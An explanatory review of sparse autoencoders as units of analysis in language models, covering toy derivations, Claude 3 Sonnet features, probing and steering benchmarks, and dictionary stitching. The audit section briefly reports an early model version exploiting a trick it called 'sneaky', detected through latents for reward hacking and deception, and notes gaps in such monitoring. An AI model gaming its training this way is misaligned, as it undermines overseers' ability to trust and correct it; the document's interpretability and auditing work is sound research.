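# Limits of sparse autoencoder features as units of analysis in language models

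## What a sparse autoencoder does to an activation, and what would make its latents real units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers at some point in the language model's processing and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may contain thousands or millions of them. Many of these directions have a meaning that a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained network runs. To explain a network, researchers first have to divide it into parts, and many have chosen the directions in an SAE's dictionary as those parts. But a direction can be easy to interpret without being a part that the model uses in its computation.

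### From neurons to directions

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear map to the sum so far, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the sum. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

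The individual entries of an activation vector make poor units. In the residual stream the axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The neurons inside a layer are not arbitrary in this way, because each passes through a nonlinear function separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

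Researchers have therefore looked for meaning in directions that cut across neurons. The linear representation hypothesis, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) state it in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, holds that a layer represents its features as a weighted sum of vectors:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, a₁ is the value of one feature, and w₁ is that feature's direction. A feature is a variable that the model represents or uses, such as "this text is in French". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Studies support the weak version with evidence that many features are directions, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering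 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers.

Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how a researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the probes had to separate "my" discs from "your" discs instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model represented the board state linearly, but relative to the player about to move.

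If features are directions, a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored more than two when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, but with some interference between them.

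*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value t, a readout along its own direction gives t, and a readout along either of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and so recovers the features exactly. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no active features. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Within that limit, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can easily access. Methods such as principal component analysis cannot list that many features,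 because they return at most one direction per dimension.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE starts from a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it consists of two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, computes one number for each dictionary entry. The function σ, for example a ReLU, sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none of them negative. The decoder, on the second line, multiplies each remaining number by a fixed direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one dictionary entry, including both its encoder and decoder parts, and it is active when its number is above zero. Many papers call latents "features",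 but here "latent" means something the SAE has learned, and "feature" means something the language model represents or uses.

Training minimizes a loss with two main terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for using many latents, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original method, S is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They preferred it to stronger methods of sparse decomposition partly because an iterative solver might extract features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the model's own layers.

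Suppose, as a toy example, that activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents: one for French text, with direction (1, 0); one for legal writing, with direction (0, 1); and one for computer code, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and decoder, each encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder bias is zero. A word in a French contract produces the activation (2.1, 1.0). The French latent is then 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0, and the legal latent is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The code latent is −1.26 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −2.16 before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. The decoder adds 2.0 × (1, 0) to 0.9 × (0, 1) and returns (2.0, 0.9). The squared error is 0.02, and the penalty is 2.9λ.

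Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together. If "French" and "code" both have a true value of 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and each latent comes out at only 0.3.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which latents are active. The following descriptions draw on Leask and colleagues and Shi and colleagues.

| Variant | Selection of active latents |
|---|---|
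| ReLU | Every latent with a positive score is active; the L1 penalty keeps their number down but also shrinks their values. |
| TopK | Only the k highest scores for each token survive. |
| BatchTopK | Training keeps the highest scores across a batch, k per token on average, so some tokens can use more latents than others. |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the penalty falls on the number of active latents instead of their size. |
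| Matryoshka | Selection works as in BatchTopK, but nested portions of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation alone, which favors general latents in the smallest portion. |

### How researchers score a dictionary

Three measures recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for, calculated as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance. Cross-entropy degradation is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction.

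Many papers convert this last measure into "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from removing the activation altogether. The score depends on how the activation is removed. For the smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, loss recovered is 0.915 when activations are set to zero and 0.876 when they are set to their mean.

In the same series, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more closely with nearly the same number of active latents. As the number of latents grew from 768 to 98,304, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 and loss recovered (against zero) rose to 0.980, while L0 only rose from 35 to 44.

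They also give different latents. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent when the dictionary grows. For instance, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a smaller dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting would be harmless if it only described one fixed set of features in more detail. It is a problem for anyone trying to determine which of the two dictionaries lists the model's own parts, because none of the three measures can settle that.

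### What a unit of analysis is for

Units are meant to let researchers understand a network one piece at a time and then put the pieces together. According to Bricken and colleagues, a decomposition would be useful if researchers can describe when each piece is active, if they can describe its effect on later layers in a way that fits the first description, and if the pieces together account for a significant portion of what the layer does.

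Their latent for Arabic script comes close to the first two. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero worsens the model's predictions of Arabic characters. But it misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic-script latent fires instead.

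A more ambitious goal is to find the pieces from which the model builds everything else. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls such a piece an atom, meaning a linear direction with a specific function in the model. If the strong feature hypothesis holds, any mechanism in the network breaks down usefully into atoms. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features in this sense or features are a convenient description after the fact.

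Leask and colleagues turn the ambition into three demands. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

Uniqueness means that there is only one such set, so two teams studying the same model would arrive at the same list. Without it, SAEs trained from different random starting points may learn different latents, so an explanation in terms of latents depends partly on the training run.

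Completeness means the set includes every feature the model uses. A monitor built on an incomplete dictionary could miss what it was meant to detect. One of the GPT-2 dictionaries, with 1,536 latents, has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The dictionary half its size has no close counterpart, and it reconstructs those tokens noticeably worse than others.

A unit is atomic if it does not divide into smaller meaningful units. Changing a unit that does divide changes several things at once. Leask and colleagues report that many latents in large dictionaries divide in this way.

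A dictionary can be useful without meeting these demands. An engineer who wants to detect Arabic text needs only one good latent. The demands apply when someone treats the dictionary as an inventory of the model's parts.

### Five assumptions

An SAE can produce such an inventory only if the model's features fit the form the SAE imposes. That form amounts to five assumptions.

1. The activation is a sum of features. The decoder can only add, so it has no way to express a feature whose contribution depends on which other features are present.
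2. Few features are active at once. The loss charges for every active latent, or the design caps their number. A variable that matters on nearly every token is therefore expensive to represent, and the SAE may do better by leaving it in the error.
3. Coefficients are not negative. A latent can be absent or present to some degree, but it cannot point backwards. If the model stores a quantity with two poles along a single line, the SAE needs a latent for each pole.
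4. Each feature is one-dimensional. A latent has one direction and one number. A variable that takes two numbers to specify, such as a position on a circle, does not fit into a single latent, although several latents can cover it piece by piece.
5. The set of directions that describes the activations most sparsely is the set that the model uses.

Shi and colleagues give a similar list but add that a feature sits within a single layer. This addition is needed because most SAEs are applied to only one layer at a time.

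The first four assumptions concern the shape of features, so one well-documented feature of the wrong shape is enough to show that they do not always hold. The fifth is harder to check. It would remain open even if every feature in the model were a sparse, positive, one-dimensional direction, because many different sets of such directions can add up to the same activations.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

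The fifth assumption conflates two meanings of "feature". Features of the activations are directions that help describe the statistical structure of the activations at a layer. One way to define them precisely is as the set of directions that allows the shortest description of those activations. Features of the model are the variables the model computes with. These can be defined precisely by drawing the whole computation as a graph, with features as nodes and their influences on one another as edges, and choosing the set of features that makes the graph simplest.

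An SAE is trained to find directions that reconstruct activations sparsely, whether or not the model uses them. Its loss depends on the activation, the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty, but not on what later layers do with any direction. There is reason to expect some of these directions to differ from the ones the model uses, because activations are transformations of text, and text is full of regularities that a model of limited size may never have learned to exploit. Such regularities can still leave patterns in the activations, and an SAE can assign latents to them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data that has no relevance to the network's function.

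Suppose we add a fourth latent to the toy dictionary, pointing along (2.0, 0.9), for "French legal text". It can reconstruct the French contract alone with a value of about 2.2, where the original pair needed values of 2.0 and 0.9. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty falls from 2.9λ to 2.2λ, so the loss on such tokens is lower with the combined latent. We can't tell from the activation (2.1, 1.0) whether the model treats "French legal text" as one thing or two, because that depends on how later layers read the activation.

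The natural way to address this is to add a latent's direction to the activation, or remove it, and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Standard SAEs are not trained on downstream effects, so Bricken and colleagues treat these effects as independent evidence that a latent is connected to the model's function. They are good evidence that a latent doesn't reflect the data alone, but weaker evidence that it is a unit. Pushing the toy activation along "French legal text" would make the output both more French and more legal, as the label predicts, even in a model that handles language and genre separately.

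Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim that some decoder can read a property from the activation sits near the bottom. The levels above it require recovering the feature's actual direction, replacing the activation without changing the model's behavior, and steering that behavior by an intervention. The top level requires an account in terms of features that correctly predicts the model's internal states and outputs under changes it was not fitted to. Calling latents the units in which a model computes is a claim at this top level, but reconstruction error and L0 are evidence only of how well a dictionary describes the activations.

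## Concepts that single latents capture: the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence that latents can be real units comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Until then, it was unclear whether SAEs would find latents as clean as the Arabic-script one in a model large enough for commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Much stronger models have since replaced Sonnet, but later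 disputes about SAEs still refer to this study.

### Evidence from activating text and from steering

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a latent's concept is present when the latent is active, and whether changing the latent's value changes the model's output to match. Their most famous example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. To test the first claim, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations against the proposed description. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The latent also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. In every language they tried, it had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article.

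Some latents track more abstract properties. One responds to a misspelled variable name in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to typos in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, so "errors in code" describes it better than "typos". Another responds to functions that add numbers, even those that only call another function to do the adding.

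To test the second claim, Templeton and colleagues steered the model. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value, and passed the edited reconstruction plus the error to the later layers. When they set the Golden Gate latent to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error latent led the model to produce an error message for correct code. Setting the same latent below zero led it to predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. These results support the claim because the researchers had named the latents using only text that activated them, and the names matched the effects of steering in contexts where the latents were inactive.

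However, getting interesting results typically required setting a latent to values outside its range on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents are normally active together. For example, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" activates the latent for the bridge itself, as well as latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks. It is hard to tell from this list which of the five latents, if any, is a unit that the model itself uses.

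Ablation, here setting a latent to zero, avoids extreme values. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose ablation most weakened "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they changed the sentence to be about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little. One would expect this if these latents carried intermediate steps of the inference. However, Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the most influential latents mainly reflected the input or the output.

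### Which concepts get a latent of their own

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods whose names are single unambiguous words, and found that whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training data. The chance that a dictionary included a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

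The training loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent for it, each occurrence costs a² in squared error. With a latent of value c, each occurrence costs (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest when c = a − λ/2. If the concept occurs on a share p of tokens, adding the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

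p(a − λ/2)²

provided that a is larger than λ/2. A concept found on one token in a million is worth a thousand times as much to the SAE as an equally strong one found on one token in a billion. With a limited number of latents, the rare concept loses out, however important it may be to the model when it does occur. (The formula also shows why the L1 penalty shrinks values: c always falls short of a by λ/2.)

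How common a concept is only partly determines whether a single latent captures it. A latent contributes one fixed direction, so it suits a concept that adds roughly the same vector whenever it is present and nothing otherwise. The Golden Gate Bridge is such a concept, since a passage either refers to it or does not. A narrow latent for a specific concept can also replace several broad ones and so reduce the sparsity penalty, as the "French legal text" latent did in the toy example. Dictionaries should therefore do best on specific, fairly common concepts that are either present or absent. However, steering with the Golden Gate latent would make the model mention the bridge even if the model represented it only by combining several features, so the same doubt applies to this latent as to the French legal one.

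Templeton and colleagues reported that they had no ground truth for checking a dictionary and could not measure well how reliably a latent responds to every instance of its concept. They thought it likely that Sonnet has orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding the rest with their methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet had. They also suspected that some features span several layers, so an SAE trained on a single layer cannot fully capture them.

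### Latents and linear probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks, such as detecting whether an activation contains a given concept. The usual tool for this is a linear probe trained on labeled examples. In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues computed directions from the same few examples they had used to find certain latents. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They warned that these results might hold only with very few examples.

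The larger comparisons that followed mostly favored probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

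Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's available methods would improve test scores. They chose the method for each task using validation data alone, because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated how well SAE probes perform. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

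They also did worse on average when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Other latents may therefore not follow a concept across languages as the Golden Gate latent does.

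Results in favor of SAEs can depend on a weak baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and the figure rose to 19.6%. It dropped to 8.7% once they also gave the baseline a good way to combine information across tokens. Newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant gain, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

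Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one safety-relevant concept, harmful intent in user requests, in more depth. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. A dense linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activation, was nearly perfect even on these new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

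Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that a probe built from a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. To see how a dense probe can win, write the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e. A probe with direction w then computes

w · x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(w · dᵢ) + w · b_dec + w · e

where fᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The probe can thus draw on thousands of latents at once, and also on whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

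Suppose that harmful intent shifts each of 400 latents by only 0.3 standard deviations, and that their noise is independent and normally distributed. A detector that sums m of these latents separates the classes by 0.3√m standard deviations. Its AUROC is about 0.58 with one latent, about 0.83 with 20, and practically 1 with all 400. A sparse probe cannot match the detector that uses all 400, even if each latent stands for a real feature.

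The experiment does not establish whether harmful intent is spread out like this. As Smith and colleagues point out, the model may have no single feature for it, or it may have one that the SAE did not learn. Information missing from the SAE's reconstruction explains at least some of the gap, because a dense probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the activation scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones. The dense probe's success does not show that its direction is a unit of the model either, since the probe may have found a useful mixture. For practical purposes, though, the probe detected the concept and the latents did not. Smith and colleagues cited this result, along with other teams' negative findings, when they announced that they would give SAE research lower priority.

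### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The Golden Gate experiment showed that steering with a latent can work, but not whether it works better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using sets of 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from existing, automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it. For methods that need training examples, they generated 144 per concept.

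In the steering test, another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
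| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, beat the latents in both detection and steering. Much of the latents' weakness in detection came from their automated descriptions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to miss abstract concepts. When they used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Similarly, the linear probe detects concepts very well but steers worse than the latents, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for producing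 it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut these results. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and filtered the matches partly by how much each latent affected the output. On the AxBench steering test, the latents they selected came close to LoRA for several forums, although prompting was still better. But Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs. They showed that some latents steer well, which is a weaker claim than that any given concept has a latent that does.

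### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

The interpretability researcher agarriga argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the loss of interest in SAEs is an overcorrection. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply more specifically to the negative results. They argue that in the tests above, the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect it or steer with it. Other methods are well suited to this. A probe on the raw activation can use information that the reconstruction loses, and prompting benefits from a model's training to follow instructions.

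SAEs should have the advantage over probes when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter. For example, a researcher who wants to find which concepts make readers click on a news headline needs a list of candidates before training a probe for each. An SAE supplies such a list, and the researcher can then check which latents predict clicks. Peng and colleagues see the same pattern in studies of which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a line of poetry.

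The probing studies provide some support for this view. While separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the dense probe's excellent results depended partly on the SAE.

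Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in datasets. After examining a latent for ungrammatical text, they suspected that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabeled, and the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. With another latent, they found that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a period and the human-written ones with a space. But logistic regression also flagged mislabeled sentences in the grammar dataset. When the team ran the classifier for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the difference in how the texts ended.

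An SAE's advantage in discovery may therefore be smaller than these examples suggest. It still has some advantage, because a classifier yields a single direction that may blend several patterns, which an SAE can separate into different latents. An SAE can also help with discovery even if its latents are not the model's units, because researchers can confirm the patterns by other means.

### Latents in Anthropic's 2026 audits

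Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in this exploratory way. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic lists SAE latents among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview more broadly (*System Card*, 2026). According to *Section 4b* of a third-party summary of that card, an automated pipeline identified latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from the model's later training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, latents for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware triggers were active while an early version of the model found and exploited a trick it called "sneaky". Such activity gives auditors a reason to look more closely. Its absence would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because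 a dictionary that lacks latents for many London boroughs may also lack one for the relevant concept.

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually begin with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important latents active in it, and then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behavior came about. They still find this "unwieldy" because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, and many of the latents concern syntax or particular words instead of anything relevant to safety.

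One experimental remedy is to average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. If 50 latents are active at a time, a turn of 500 tokens gives 25,000 activations to inspect with an ordinary SAE and only 50 with a turn-averaged one. Researchers trained both kinds on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant names 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 (the right answer is 88). The most active ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

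A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents to ordinary latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. The turn-averaged latents were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% success against 95%, because ordinary latents often reveal specific words. Averaging helps auditors, but it also takes the latents further from the units of the model's computation, because the model's layers work on the activations of individual tokens, not on averages over a turn.

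## Compositional structure: blue squares and the Einstein latent

Latents trained on single tokens can also merge several of the model's features, as the "French legal text" latent did in the toy example. Whether such merging lowers the training loss depends partly on how many features are active together.

### When sparsity favors combinations

Suppose a model has one direction for each of three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and its later layers use color and shape separately. A blue square then adds the "blue" and "square" directions to the activation. Leask and colleagues compare two dictionaries for this case. The factored dictionary has six latents, one for each color and each shape, and two of them are active for every object. The composed dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination, and only one is active for every object. Both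 can reconstruct the activations, but the composed dictionary is sparser, so training an SAE with room for nine latents can favor a "blue square" latent even if color and shape vary independently.

The composed dictionary loses its sparsity advantage when several colors and shapes are present at once. With k of each, the factored dictionary uses 2k latents. The composed dictionary uses k², one for every pairing, if each composed latent is active whenever both of its parts are. The composed dictionary is therefore sparser when k is 1, the two tie when k is 2, and the factored dictionary is sparser for larger k. With five colors and five shapes, the factored dictionary uses 10 latents and the composed one uses 25. Composed dictionaries also need far more entries. Covering a hundred colors and a hundred shapes takes 200 factored latents or 10,000 composed ones.

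This count matters for SAEs that limit the number of active latents. The older L1 penalty instead depends on the sum of the latents' values, and in this example it favors combinations at every k. If all the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the factored latents' values add up to 2k. The k² composed latents can produce the same reconstruction with a value of √2/k each, which adds up to about 1.4k. Under an L1 penalty, a limited dictionary size therefore discourages combinations more than the penalty does.

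Neither calculation involves the later layers, so the sparser dictionary may not be the one that matches the model, as with "French legal text". Even where the factored dictionary is sparser, a model might treat each combination as a unit because combinations are useful for what it computes next.

Researchers can impose the factored form by choosing the concepts in advance, but this requires them to already know the factors. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) takes this approach with the vectors that represent text prompts in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and reports that the method supports new combinations of known concepts.

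### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to find out what larger dictionaries add. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum, so a researcher can take a latent from one dictionary and add its contribution to another's reconstruction. They did this with their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and with two Gemma Scope dictionaries, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

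Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one should reduce the smaller one's error if the latent carries information the smaller one lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the stitched reconstruction counts it twice and the error should rise. Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

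*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one.

| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its mean squared error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary therefore lacks some information altogether, besides describing other information more coarsely.

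The boundary between the two types is less clear. About a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, and Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each, barely above the threshold. One that combines three equally has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new. The measured effect on the error is therefore better evidence of incompleteness than the label "novel".

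Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, but they cannot simply be added to it. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in the larger dictionary to every latent in the smaller one that exceeded the similarity threshold, then swapped whole groups of linked latents. The swaps almost always lowered L0. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. Some groups showed ordinary feature splitting, with one broad latent linked to several narrow ones. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary was close to several from the smaller one, as "blue square" would be to both "blue" and "square". This would be expected if larger dictionaries also combine features.

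Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes into "Frankenstein" SAEs and retrained the decoders. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304, which suggests that the larger dictionary uses many of its latents to describe the same information more sparsely. However, the Frankenstein SAEs use more latents per token, so the comparison is not quite fair. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Bussmann and Leask were unsure whether the higher L0 is a disadvantage, since researchers may want a low L0 only as a sign that latents are interpretable.

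### What the Einstein latent contains

Stitching compares whole dictionaries. To decompose individual latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from an average of about four meta-latents, drawn from a new dictionary of 2,304.

In the best-known result, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions make sense more generally, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly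 for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of small ordinary dictionaries, especially those of one with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in a large dictionary are, at least roughly, combinations of latents in a small one.

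This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it does not establish that the parts are the model's units. The meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remainder could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The Einstein latent may well represent more than its meta-latents combined, unlike a blue square in the toy model, which is only blue plus square.

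Alternatively, the model may have a separate Einstein feature and also activate "scientist" and "German" whenever Einstein comes up. The sparsest solution would then be a single latent that points along the sum of all three. The Einstein feature would be real, but the latent would mix it with the other two.

The choice of 2,304 meta-latents also affects the result. A meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary could copy it, and a smaller one might produce broader parts. Meta-latents come from the same pressure toward sparsity as ordinary latents, so they may also be combinations. The matching test cannot determine whether they are, because it measures whether the descriptions fit together. Its four wrong options were also random latents, which were probably easy to rule out.

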